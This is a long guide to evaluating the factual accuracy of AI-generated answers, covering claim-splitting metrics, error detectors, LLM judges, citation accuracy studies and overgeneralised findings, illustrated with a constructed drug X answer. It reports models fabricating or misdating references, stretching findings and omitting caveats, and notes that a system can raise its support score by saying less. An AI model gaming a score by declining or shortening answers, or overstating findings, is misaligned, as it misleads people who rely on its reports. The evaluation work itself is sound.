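FActScore has no label for partial support. If only full support counts, the score is 2 ÷ 7, or 29%. If partial support also counts, it is 5 ÷ 7, or 71%. *InsightRAG* uses the lenient rule for its support rate, which would count most of the near-correct errors in this example as supported because they fall under "partly supported".

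The split matters as much as the rule. Suppose that only full support counts and the reviewer treats each sentence as one claim. All four sentences then fail, and the score is 0%. Now suppose that a program splits the answer more finely:

- There is a drug called X. (supported)
- Researchers studied it. (supported)
- Their study was published in 2019. (not supported)
- The study measured blood pressure. (supported)
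- Blood pressure fell on drug X. (supported)
- The people in the study were older. (supported)
- Drug X prevents strokes. (not supported)
- Experts have issued recommendations on drug X. (supported)
- They recommend it as the first treatment. (not supported)
- Anyone over 65 with high blood pressure can take it. (not supported)

The same text now scores 6 ÷ 10, or 60%. Some of the gain comes from trivial claims such as the first, and the rest comes from losing an error. The original sentence stretched the finding to older people in general, but the program separated the finding from the group, and "The people in the study were older" is true on its own. Two FActScores are therefore comparable only if the same method produced the claims, and a reviewer should stop splitting once a further cut would separate a finding from the people or conditions it applies to.

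### Adding a measure of what is missing

Like the tests of faithfulness and factual accuracy, this score doesn't detect omissions, however finely someone splits the answer. "Blood pressure fell on drug X" scores 100% by itself, even though it doesn't mention kidney disease. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate and describes her exclusion from the succession, but doesn't explain how she regained her place and became queen. They recommend publishing the number of claims per answer and the share of prompts the system declined alongside the score, because a system can raise its score by saying less.

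Later methods combine the score, which is a form of *precision*, with *recall*, the share of what an answer should contain that it does contain. In the best-known version, F1@K, which Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2024, the evaluator chooses a number *K* of supported claims that a full answer ought to have. If *S* claims are supported and *N* are not:

- precision = S ÷ (S + N)
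- recall = S ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With the seven-claim split and *K* set to 8, the drug X answer has a precision of 2 ÷ 7 (29%), a recall of 2 ÷ 8 (25%) and an F1@K of 27%. The one-claim answer about blood pressure has a precision of 100% but a recall of 1 ÷ 8 (12.5%), so its F1@K is 22%.

This penalises short answers, but it counts supported claims regardless of which facts they cover. An answer could reach eight by naming the hospitals and describing the placebo, and still leave out the kidney warning. A stricter kind of recall uses a list of facts that the answer must include. If the list for drug X had the size of the effect, its duration and the kidney warning, the constructed answer would contain none of the three. This measure depends on the quality of the list, which someone who knows the subject has to write.

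### True claims in a misleading order

Checking claims one at a time also misses errors in how they fit together. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test built around this weakness. In its example, a man is violent before a breakup and before the woman goes out with someone else. Putting the outing first makes it look like the cause of the violence, although every event in the new account happened.

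The team had a language model divide each of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events. They shuffled the events, and the model wrote them up in the new order as a story that flowed smoothly from one event to the next. They measured difficulty by the share of event pairs in reversed order. Five events make ten pairs, so reversing one pair gives 10%, which falls in the hardest of the four levels.

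Each checking method scored the true and the false accounts against the original text. The researchers reported the results as AUC, the chance that a method rates a true account above a false one, so guessing would score 50%. FActScore got 50.5%. GPT-4o mini, reading the whole account at once, got 64.2%, the best of any existing method, but fell to 58.6% at the hardest level. FActScore used the same model to check claims, so the gap of almost 14 points came from judging the claims separately. The researchers' method, which checks the order of events as well as the facts, improved on the earlier claim-by-claim methods by more than 8%.

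Larger models might do much better, and AI answers usually aren't stories, but the problem is easy to reproduce with two sentences about drug X: "Patients who stayed on X had fewer strokes. A guideline panel now recommends it as the first treatment." Both sentences match the record, but together they suggest that the panel recommended X because these patients had fewer strokes, a reason that isn't in the record.

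Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe a real case in which the order of events mattered. Their system answered a question about early "shake-down" tests of a microphone array but left out the main initial test, from which the engineers had learned most of their lessons. The scientist who knew the project recorded an omission and a chronological error. The model developer who reviewed the same answer noted only that details were missing.

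### How well software finds subtle errors

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is one of the main collections for testing error detectors. Six language models wrote 17,790 responses from supplied material, and human annotators marked every passage that departed from it. They classified each passage as a *conflict* with the material (an intrinsic error) or *baseless information* added to it (an extrinsic error). Either kind can be *evident*, such as a wrong number or a made-up detail, or *subtle*, such as a word with a different implication or an inference that goes beyond the text.

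An evident error in this sense can still be nearly correct. In one example, the source passage said that the best time for 3D ultrasounds is 20 to 32 weeks of pregnancy and that the best pictures come at 24 to 30 weeks. A model gave 20 to 32 weeks for the best pictures. The annotators called this an evident conflict because the passage plainly contradicts it, but someone without the passage would have no reason to doubt the model's answer.

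GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest general model in the test, flagged 97.9% of the responses that contained an error, but only 46.9% of its flags were right. For every 100 faulty responses, it caught about 98 and wrongly flagged about 111 sound ones. When it had to mark the faulty words, it found 60.9% of them, but only 18.4% of the text it marked was wrong. The detectors in the study found evident errors more easily than subtle ones.

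*Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) reports more recent results for one specialised detector, which suggest that a different distinction matters more. The table shows the share of faulty text that the detector found in answers and summaries from the same collection.

| | Evident | Subtle |
|---|---|---|
| Baseless information | 75.8% | 82.9% |
| Conflict with the source | 15.8% | 18.3% |

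The figure for subtle conflicts is based on only 339 characters of text, compared with over 8,000 for evident conflicts. The researchers conjecture that baseless passages stand out because they add information that the source lacks. A conflict often reuses the source's words with one detail changed, as the ultrasound answer did. A detector of this kind would therefore probably flag an invented second trial of drug X but miss a near-correct error such as "2019" in place of "2021".

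#### Errors that the annotators missed

Researchers score detectors against labels from human annotators, who also miss near-correct errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares the original RAGTruth labels with a revised set. The two sets differed on 1,546 responses, and the first annotators had marked no error in 676 of these. The revision marked another 3,540 passages as faulty. Unsupported generalisations made up 39% of them, numerical or logical inconsistencies 25%, and inferences stated as fact 18%. In one of these passages, the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew" when the source had reported 100 people ill, including 95 passengers and 5 crew.

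The revised labels may also contain mistakes. But if they are mostly right, scoring against the original labels counted a false alarm each time a detector correctly flagged one of these errors. Published accuracy figures would then be least reliable for overstatement.

*FaithBench* (2024) let annotators label doubtful parts of a summary "questionable" or "benign" instead of only consistent or hallucinated. It contains article summaries on which existing detectors had often disagreed, and those detectors were only about 50% accurate on them. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) later tested language models as judges of the same material. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 84.0% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on sound and on faulty summaries, while a small Llama model reached 60.8%. o3-mini was clearly more accurate than the earlier detectors, but it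 still misjudged about one in six of these hard cases.

#### Results by type of error

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of error types. The study paired correct answers with versions containing one planted error: a fabricated fact, a reversed piece of logic, an overclaim or an omitted qualification. Seven models acted as judges and picked the better answer in each pair. Most judges scored above 90% on most of the abilities tested across the full set of 2,092 pairs, so the paper also reports results for 245 hard items that at least one judge got wrong.

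On these hard items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge overall, at 89.7%, but it chose correctly on only 59.2% of the omissions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored 80.5% overall and 70.5% on omissions. All seven judges were within 14.1 points of each other on omissions, so none can have scored above about 73%. Guessing would give 50%. Judges that were better at spotting fabricated facts tended to be worse at spotting omissions. A similar pattern held in another hard set, which the team built without reference to the judges' mistakes. There, the two judges most sensitive to omissions were among the bottom three overall.

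The judges differed more in accuracy on overclaims. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right answer in 90.8% of the hard overclaim items and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 72.4%. A good overall score won't show this difference, so anyone choosing a model to screen for overclaims should test it on them.

All seven judges date from 2024 or 2025, and current models may well do better. But the task was easier than ordinary checking in one respect, because the judges had the complete answer next to the incomplete one, while a reviewer usually has only the incomplete one.

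*C2-Faith* (2026) found a related weakness in judges of step-by-step reasoning. When the researchers deleted a small share of the steps, DeepSeek-V3.1's completeness scores had almost no relation to how much was missing. The same model detected the highest share of planted errors, but partly because it objected so readily that it also objected to 29.6% of sound reasoning. Valjakka and colleagues found the same trade-off in newer judges, where changing the prompt reduced GPT-5.4's false alarms but made it miss more errors.

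#### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can also flag a faulty claim without finding the fault. Li and colleagues had another model examine the explanations behind correct verdicts. On the hard items, Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations identified the relevant problem 83.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 44.4%. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests judges on deliberately incomplete records and scores them by the reason they give, because a judge can easily flag a record for the wrong reason. It also cites earlier research in which judges checking citations accepted claims that went beyond the cited passage.

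Shared wording is one likely cause of mistakes in claim checking. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) categorizes the mistakes of a small model trained for the study to check claims. In one category, the model predicted support because the claim and the source used similar words. Models can also miss changes to numbers. In an example from *NumPert* (2025), researchers changed the revenue figure in a true claim from 5,000,000 dollars to fifty million, and a model still classed the claim as true.

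Ordinary code can prevent some of these mistakes. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a program accepts a model's finding only if it passes a series of tests:

- The quotation offered as evidence must appear in the source as one continuous passage.
- A second model, acting as auditor, must reach the same reading of the evidence as the first.
- The auditor must confirm that it checked the context and that the quotations cover the whole claim.
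- The scope of the quotations must match the scope of the claim.
- The conclusion must follow directly or by arithmetic.

If no finding passes, the system gives no verdict. The first test is exact, so an invented quotation can't pass. The other tests are weaker because the code can only require that a model has marked the scope as matching. If the model marks "older people" as a match for "aged 65 to 80 with mild high blood pressure", the program will accept an overstated claim supported by a genuine quotation.

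Using several judges has limited benefit. *C2-Faith* found that its judges made mostly different mistakes, and suggests that combining them could catch over 98% of planted errors. But flagging a claim whenever any judge objects also increases false alarms. On the FaithBench summaries, a majority vote of three models scored 80.7%, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4o, the best of the three.

### How often cited sources support the claims

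SourceCheckup, a method that Wu and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, uses a model as a judge to measure how well AI answers to medical questions match the references they cite. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes an earlier round, in which SourceCheckup generated questions like those on medical forums, collected each model's response and sources, split the response into statements and checked every statement against the sources. The round covered five models, 1,200 questions and over 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. The judging model agreed with the consensus of physicians more often than the physicians agreed with each other.

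Most of the five models did poorly at producing relevant sources. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, later results from SourceCheckup showed that answers with working links were not always fully supported, even when the model looked up sources before writing.

When answers are long, the share of fully supported answers will be much lower than the share of supported statements, even for the same system. If each statement has a 95% chance of being supported by a source, and the statements are independent, an answer with ten statements has only about a 60% chance of being fully supported (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60).

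Newer measurements cover *deep research* tools, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports with references. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that 12.5% of the statements from GPT-5's deep research mode were unsupported and 79.1% of its citations were accurate. Among the other five agents it tested, the share of unsupported statements ranged from 53.6% to 97.5%.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two more benchmarks. On DRBench, a set of 100 research tasks at doctoral level, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a set of 100 tasks drawn from actual use of Perplexity, the best system reached only 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The benchmarks use different tasks and grading methods, so the gap between 94% and 65% doesn't show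 that systems got worse. The figures show that unsupported citations were common even in the better tools of 2025 and early 2026, but they don't give a rate for today's models. They also don't separate overstated claims from claims unrelated to the source.

### What to give to software and what to read

The evidence favours using software to decide where a person looks first. How far to trust it depends on the error.

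| Error | What software can do | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source or quotation | Look up the source and match the quotation exactly | Look into failed matches |
| Added detail that the source lacks | Flag most cases | Decide whether the detail is true and needs another source |
| Wrong date or number | Extract the figures from both texts and compare them with code | Confirm that both figures describe the same thing |
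| Overstated finding or causal overreach | Put the claim next to the closest passage and flag likely cases | Read the passage and compare its scope and strength with the claim |
| False consensus | Collect statements from several bodies | Judge whether they amount to agreement |
| Dropped exception or stripped context | Compare the answer with a list of required facts, if someone has written one | Read the source for what the answer leaves out |
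| Misleading order | Compare dates and sequences | Read the whole answer after checking its parts |

The evidence is weakest for causal overreach and false consensus, because none of these tests gives a separate accuracy figure for either. A tool that checks claims against only the cited source can't detect false consensus if that source comes from the one panel that recommends drug X.

A worked case shows what screening saves. Suppose that a set of answers contains 200 claims, 20 of them wrong, and that a tool catches 80% of the wrong claims and wrongly flags 10% of the others:

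- wrong claims flagged: 0.80 × 20 = 16
- sound claims flagged: 0.10 × 180 = 18
- claims for a person to check: 16 + 18 = 34
- wrong claims left among the 166 unflagged: 20 − 16 = 4

The reviewer reads 34 passages instead of 200. The four remaining errors are probably of the kinds the tool handles worst, so the reviewer should spend some of the time saved checking unflagged claims, starting with those that could cause harm.

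## Checking dates and references

Dates and references are usually the easiest details in an answer to check, because publishers and libraries keep records of them. But one study can have several correct years. Researchers may run it in one year, post a *preprint* (a version put online before a journal or conference publishes the work) the next, and publish the article a year after that. An answer is wrong when it gives the year of one of these events as the year of another.

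### How a year goes wrong

| Mistake | Check |
|---|---|
| The year of a preprint given as the year of publication | Look for a journal or conference version and use the year of the version that the answer names |
| The year of a study given as the year of publication | Find the study dates in the methods section and the publication date on the publisher's page |
| The year of one edition given for another | Open the edition from that year and see whether it contains the claim |
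| The date of a report given as the date of the event | Read the report for the date of the event itself |

*Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) examines errors in the references of computing-education papers. The paper was online in 2026, but its official year is 2027 because the conference takes place that February. A reference that names the conference and gives 2026 would be wrong.

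A paper's first author and results can change between versions, as well as its year. *CiteAudit*, a 2026 paper about software that checks references, has a different first author in its current version than in the February version that some researchers cite. Its main score on real reference lists also changed, from 0.903 to 0.838. A reviewer who checked a reference to the February version against the current one would wrongly count both differences as errors.

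Editions cause similar trouble in medicine. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, updates its reviews as new trials appear. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that 66 of 240 responses from Claude mentioned Cochrane reviews. Only 11 of those referred to the 2026 review on the topic. The other 55 referred to an earlier edition or didn't specify one.

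The date of a report is often close to the date of the event, so it is easy to overlook when an answer confuses the two. A newspaper from 1 January 2026 mostly covers events of 2025, and a government report from 2026 may contain figures for 2024.

In the constructed answer, changing "2019" to "2021" is enough to correct the date, but giving both years is clearer:

> A trial that ran in 2019 and appeared in a journal in 2021 showed that drug X lowers blood pressure in older people.

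The rest of the sentence still overstates the finding. The later follow-up on strokes is a separate report, so it needs its own date and reference.

### How much difference to allow

The reference checker in *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) allows some variation, because flagging every preprint would produce so many false alarms that the real errors would be hard to find. It searches for the cited work and gives the results to a language model, which decides whether they match the reference. For academic papers, every word of the title has to match, but the model may accept initials, shortened author lists and different forms of a journal's name. It may also accept a year up to two years off if the difference is between a preprint and the published version.

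The condition about preprints matters as much as the two years. The gap between 2019 and 2021 is exactly two years, so a program that checked only the gap would accept the wrong date for drug X, even though the record mentions no preprint. A reviewer should find the preprint before accepting the difference. The model's final instruction is also looser than the rule because it bases the verdict only on the title and authors, which are enough to show that a paper exists but not that its year is right.

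*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses a stricter rule that requires the year to exactly match that of a real version of the paper. This rule would reject 2019 for drug X. But the details can each match a different version, so a reference with the preprint's year and the journal's name would pass. The safest approach is to decide which version the reference describes and check every detail against that one.

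#### False alarms on real reference lists

Shi and colleagues tested their software on two sets of references. The first had 2,500 real references in which they had changed the title, the authors or another detail, and 3,586 correct ones. The second had 467 faulty references and 2,889 correct ones from actual manuscripts and scholarly records. They call all the faulty references hallucinated, even those where the paper is real and one detail in the reference is wrong.

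The software caught 95% of the faulty references in the second set and wrongly flagged 5% of the correct ones. These rates are good, but most flags could still be false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 references are faulty:

- faulty references flagged: 0.95 × 30 ≈ 29
- correct references flagged: 0.05 × 970 ≈ 49
- share of flags that are right: 29 ÷ (29 + 49) ≈ 37%

General-purpose models did much worse on the second set. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 48% of the correct references in the set from real sources, but none in the set with planted errors. GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught 72.4% of the faulty references in both sets, which is partly why Shi and colleagues describe the sets as consistent. But its false alarm rate also rose, from 17% to 47%. Anyone choosing a tool should therefore test it on ordinary reference lists, which are messier than the clean records researchers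 plant errors in.

### How often models get references wrong

In 2023, invented references were the main problem. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) checked 636 references from literature reviews that ChatGPT had written without web search. According to Rao and Callison-Burch's summary, 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were to works that didn't exist. Among the references to real works, 22% of GPT-3.5's and 16% of GPT-4's had wrong dates.

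Rao and Callison-Burch tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, newer models that could search the web. They chose 931 papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Some were among the most cited in their field, some had few citations for their journal or conference, and some were from 2025 or 2026. The researchers gave each model each paper's title and first author, or both authors if there were two, and asked for a reference in BibTeX, a text format that puts each detail in a labelled field.

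This produced 2,793 references, which the researchers scored on nine fields: type of publication, authors, title, year, journal or conference, volume, issue number, pages and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). They gave each field one of six labels.

| Label | Meaning | Share of scored fields |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Matches some real version of the paper | 83.6% |
| Missing | The record has a value but the model gave none | 10.1% |
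| Partially correct | Overlaps with the right value, such as a shortened list of authors | 3.5% |
| Fabricated | Has no identifiable source | 1.8% |
| Substituted | Comes from a different paper or the wrong version | 1.0% |
| Not applicable | The paper has no such detail | Not scored |

Only 50.9% of the references had every field right, but the rest did not all contain false statements. Missing and partially correct fields made up about 83% of the errors, and many of the partially correct ones were titles with small formatting differences. The models most often left out the issue number, an omission that rarely misleads anyone. A missing DOI matters more because it makes the paper harder to find.

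Some of the errors were also matters of judgement. Ordinary code labelled 93.6% of the fields, and a language model labelled the rest. A human relabelled 521 of the harder cases from all stages of the study and agreed with the model on 80.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.67. Many of the disagreements were about versions of a paper, because the model tended to treat a preprint's DOI as belonging to a different paper, while the human recognised the preprint as an earlier version of the same one.

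The score for authors, by contrast, is generous because it required only the first author's surname to match. Requiring all the surnames to match lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 79.6%. A third of the references that failed only this stricter test left out co-authors, and about a quarter differed only in how a name was written.

#### Recent papers

The age and fame of a paper made more difference than its field or the choice of model.

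| Correct fields | Popular papers | Rarely cited papers | Recent papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 98.7% | 88.3% | 67.0% |
| First author | 97.3% | 90.4% | 79.8% |
| DOI | 90.0% | 73.0% | 52.2% |
| Pages | 93.2% | 74.9% | 41.4% |
| All fields | 92.7% | 82.0% | 65.0% |

A reviewer with limited time should therefore start with the newest papers. The 33% of recent papers without a correct year include some for which the model gave no year, so fewer than 33% have a false year.

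The models searched for more than 97% of the recent papers, so a failure to search doesn't explain their errors on these papers. Rao and Callison-Burch think that a model often finds the right paper and then writes the reference from memory instead of copying what it found. This would explain why the models do so well on famous papers, but the researchers couldn't confirm it because the companies' systems don't show where each detail came from. A large drop isn't inevitable, since Gemini lost only 9.7 percentage points between popular and recent papers, while Claude lost 38.7.

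### Why errors cluster

The figures of 83.6% and 50.9% also show how errors are distributed. If each field had the same chance of being wrong, regardless of the others, far fewer references would be fully correct:

- scored fields per reference: 23,103 ÷ 2,793 ≈ 8.3
- expected share of fully correct references: 0.836^8.3 ≈ 23%
- actual share: 50.9%

Errors therefore cluster in some references, and the faulty ones had about 2.8 wrong fields each. This is partly because some papers are harder than others, but errors also cluster among papers of similar difficulty. For recent papers, the same calculation predicts that about 3% of references would be fully correct, but about 30% were.

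Rao and Callison-Burch describe two patterns of failure. In *wholesale substitution*, the model gives the details of a different paper. They asked GPT-5 for a 2016 paper by Yamashita and others on a cancer of the urinary tract, and it returned another 2016 paper on the same disease with the same first author, along with its journal, volume and page range. In an *isolated field error*, the model identifies the right paper but gets one or two details wrong. Gemini correctly identified a 2012 paper on social networks but gave its pages as 539–547 instead of 548–556, a range of the right length but nine pages too low.

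Of the 1,372 faulty references, 895 (65.2%) had only one or two wrong fields, while 14 (1.0%) had three or more fields from another paper. The other 463 had at least three wrong fields, but fewer than three came from another paper.

The researchers also found that when the year was wrong, the journal or conference was wrong 87% of the time and the DOI 91% of the time. They take this to mean that the model had found the wrong paper. But missing fields seem a more likely explanation for much of this pattern, since there were only 14 clear cases of substitution. In 23 cases the model returned no usable reference, and each of these counted as an error in every field.

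They suggest checking the author, journal and year to catch a wholesale substitution. All three are necessary. In the Yamashita example, the first author and year were right, and only the journal revealed the substitution. Comparing the full title would also have caught it, and a reviewer looking up the paper already has the title.

### Correcting a reference from a database

Asking a chatbot to check its own reference risks getting a second version from memory. Rao and Callison-Burch instead had the models correct their references against database records, in a process with two stages:

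1. The model writes a reference with the help of web search.
2. A program called clibib looks up the paper's record in publishers' and library databases. The model then compares the two without searching again. If the titles match, it replaces its own details with those from the record, and keeps its own only where the record has none.

This raised the share of correct fields from 83.6% to 91.5% and the share of fully correct references from 50.9% to 78.3%. Only 0.8% of the previously correct fields became worse. When GPT-5 and Claude searched, looked up the record and wrote the reference in one process, 4.8% of the correct fields became worse.

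The two-stage process fully corrected 57.9% of the references with isolated errors, but only 14.3% of those with wholesale substitutions, where the reference is to the wrong paper. One likely reason for the lower rate is the instruction to keep the original reference if the titles differ. This prevents a bad search result from overwriting a good reference, but it also leaves references to the wrong paper in place.

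Two features of the experiment may have made the process look better than it would be in ordinary use. The program looked up each paper by the link, DOI or title in the researchers' own list, whereas a reviewer may have only the chatbot's faulty reference. It also used the same server that supplied many of the correct answers. To address this overlap, the researchers examined the three fields they could compare against a second database and found a larger improvement there. However, that database covered only 8.8% of the quantum computing papers, which weakens the check.

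When a person can identify the right paper, copying its database record directly is better still. Rao and Callison-Burch cite an experiment by Stefan Szeider in which a model retrieved 104 computer science papers. Exporting the record without letting the model rewrite it gave perfect references 82.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for web search alone.

Databases contain mistakes too. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors didn't seem to match the records of the ACM Digital Library, a large collection of computing papers. In 229 (28%), the reference was correct in the published PDF but wrong in the library's copy. Another 188 were acceptable variants. A mismatch with a database is therefore a reason to open the paper before counting an error.

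### References in medical answers

Liu and colleagues, a team led from the US National Institutes of Health, tested three more recent chatbots in July 2026. They asked each chatbot questions from 20 new Cochrane reviews as a patient, a clinician and a researcher, four times in each role, which gave 720 responses. They asked for individual studies and told the chatbots not to rely on reviews, then compared the studies in each response with those Cochrane's experts had included.

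| | ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations matched to a real study | 3,792 | 2,956 | 928 |
| Matched citations with a metadata error | 55 (1.5%) | 175 (5.9%) | 2 (0.2%) |
| Citations that matched no real publication | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Average number of studies per response | 15.8 | 12.3 | 3.9 |
| Average share of Cochrane's included studies found | 63.1% | 37.0% | 17.3% |

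Of the 7,676 matched citations, 232 (3.0%) had a metadata error, such as a wrong lead author, year or journal. That is about ten times the number of citations that matched no real publication. In Walters and Wilder's earlier study, by contrast, GPT-4 invented slightly more references than it misdated. The two studies used different methods, so this comparison is rough, but a reviewer of current answers should expect more real references with errors than invented ones.

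The 3.0% can't be compared directly with the 49.1% of faulty references in Rao and Callison-Burch's study either. They wanted a complete reference and counted every missing detail as an error. Liu and colleagues let the chatbots cite studies in any form and accepted whatever was enough to identify the study, so a short citation could be wrong in fewer ways.

A list of accurate references can also be very incomplete. Gemini made the fewest metadata errors but found the smallest share of the studies that Cochrane included. Across all three chatbots, the average response contained 39.2% of those studies, and all 720 responses together contained only 74.2%. Part of the difference between the chatbots comes from how many studies they cited. ChatGPT cited about four times as many as Gemini, and the proportion on Cochrane's list was similar for both.

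The results also depended on who seemed to be asking. Responses to researchers contained 42.8% of the included studies, those to clinicians 38.6% and those to patients 36.1%. The list also changed when a question was repeated, least for ChatGPT and most for Gemini.

The chatbots tended to miss smaller studies. With each doubling of a study's size, the odds that at least one response would cite it rose by about 50%, after the researchers allowed for its age, its citation count and whether it was free to read. A chatbot's list may therefore leave out many small trials. Whether this makes the answer misleading depends on what those trials found, which Liu and colleagues didn't examine.

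They also didn't test whether the citations supported the claims beside them.

### Dates in Google's AI Overviews

Many wrong dates appear in the text of an answer rather than in its references. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, contain examples. The New York Times asked Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, to test the Overviews with over 4,000 questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. Oumi ran the test in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. Search Engine Land reports that the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%.

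According to The Decoder, the share of correct answers that the linked sources didn't fully support rose from 37% in the first round to 56% in the second. Oumi itself reports that only 39% of the overviews in the second round were both correct and fully supported, and that the sources supported 67% of the individual claims.

Oumi counted an overview as correct if it answered the question correctly, without checking the other facts in it. Search Engine Land describes an overview that gave the right age at death for the former baseball player Dick Drago, but the wrong date of death. If someone had asked only for his age, this overview would have counted as correct. The right age may make the date look reliable, although it only narrows the date to the year between two birthdays.

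In another case, someone asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times article, reports that Google's AI overview answered 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, and Jamaica's Daily Gleaner covered the opening the next day. According to an excerpt on Slashdot, two of the three pages the overview linked to didn't discuss the date, and the third, from Wikipedia, gave two different years.

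When sources disagree like this, a report from the time is usually the best evidence. Arithmetic can help too. The museum opened on the fifth anniversary of Marley's death, and he died in 1981, so the year must be 1986.

Google rejected the analysis. Its spokesperson Ned Adriance said it "has serious holes" and didn't reflect what people actually search for. Google also pointed out that SimpleQA contains wrong answers. Oumi replied that Google's models score within about 3% of their usual result on a corrected version of the test, which Google made from about a quarter of the questions. Oumi's reply addresses the complaint about wrong answers, but not the one about realistic searches. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately difficult, so the error rate for everyday searches could be quite different.

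The figures for support are less certain than those for accuracy. Oumi compared each overview with the passages that Google's links highlighted, but Google's model may have used other parts of the same pages. Oumi's own model judged whether the passages supported the claims, and the company describes checking a sample of only 25 accurate overviews by hand. Its account is also inconsistent about which model judged accuracy, naming GPT-5 in one passage and GPT-4 in another.

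A reviewer should list every date in an answer, including those the user didn't ask for, along with the event each one belongs to.

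## Checking how far a finding has been stretched

With its date corrected, the first sentence about drug X still ends "lowers blood pressure in older people", which is broader than what the trial found. An answer stretches a finding when it leaves out the details that limit it. The details to check are the people studied, the size of the effect, the tense, the duration and the *hedges*, words such as "may" or "suggests" that mark uncertainty. A reviewer can list these from the source, then compare the answer with the list item by item.

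| Detail | Question for the source | Trial of drug X | Constructed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Who took part? | 240 adults aged 65 to 80 with mild high blood pressure, none with kidney disease | "older people" |
| Quantity | How large was the effect, and compared with what? | 4 mmHg more than on placebo | None |
| Tense | Do the authors report what happened or what happens in general? | "fell" | "lowers" |
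| Duration | How long did the researchers follow people? | 12 weeks | None |
| Hedges | Which words mark uncertainty? | None | None |

Four of the five items differ. The record has no hedge on this finding, so the answer had none to lose. If the article had concluded that X "may lower" blood pressure, "showed that drug X lowers" would have been a fifth difference. Restoring the details gives this sentence:

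> A trial run in 2019 and published in a journal in 2021 found that drug X lowered blood pressure by 4 mmHg more than placebo over 12 weeks in adults aged 65 to 80 with mild high blood pressure.

Some differences matter more than others. "Older people" includes a 90-year-old with severe high blood pressure, who would not have been enrolled in the trial but might act on the answer. The change from "fell" to "lowers" matters less if other trials have found the same effect. A useful test is to name someone the answer covers but the source doesn't, and ask what would happen if that person relied on the answer.

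### Where to copy the details from

The abstract is the quickest place to find these details, but authors often state their main result more firmly there than in the discussion. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, gave full articles from eight journals to GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. The model rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors claimed their main result in the abstract, discussion and conclusion. Of about 34,000 articles, 14,149 received scores for all three sections. The discussion had the lowest average score in six of the eight journals. In the other two, which cover the humanities and social science, the sections scored about the same.

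All eight journals belong to one publisher. Thelwall chose not to compare the scores with human judgements, because the question was how a model would read the sections. The model also saw each whole article before scoring its parts, so the study didn't test what a model writes when it has only the abstract. Models often have only the abstract, since many articles are behind paywalls.

Machine-learning abstracts contain fewer hedges than they did before language models came into wide use. In *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of papers from the field, words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words of abstract, a drop of 22.8%. Researchers who let a model polish their prose may have caused the drop, but other changes in the field might also explain it, and the comparison doesn't cover other disciplines.

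A reviewer should take the population and duration from the methods section, the size of the effect from the results, and the hedges from the discussion.

### How often chatbots broaden a conclusion

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured this kind of error. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Of these, 4,300 summarised abstracts and 600 summarised full medical articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from four leading medical journals and half from four multidisciplinary ones, including *Nature* and *Science*.

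The researchers looked for three shifts between the original and the summary:

- **From a quantity to a generic statement.** A *generic statement* is a general claim with no quantity attached. "Children like sweets" is generic, and it could mean some, most or all children.
- **From past to present tense.** One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" more early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. In ChatGPT-3.5's summary, coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
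- **From description to recommendation.** One abstract described its results as supporting the Mediterranean diet for patients with heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summary was that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach".

A text counted as having a broad conclusion if it made at least one claim about its results that was generic, in the present tense, or a recommendation. Two specialists coded the texts. A third, who didn't know which texts were summaries, coded 100 of the texts and agreed closely with the other two (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95).

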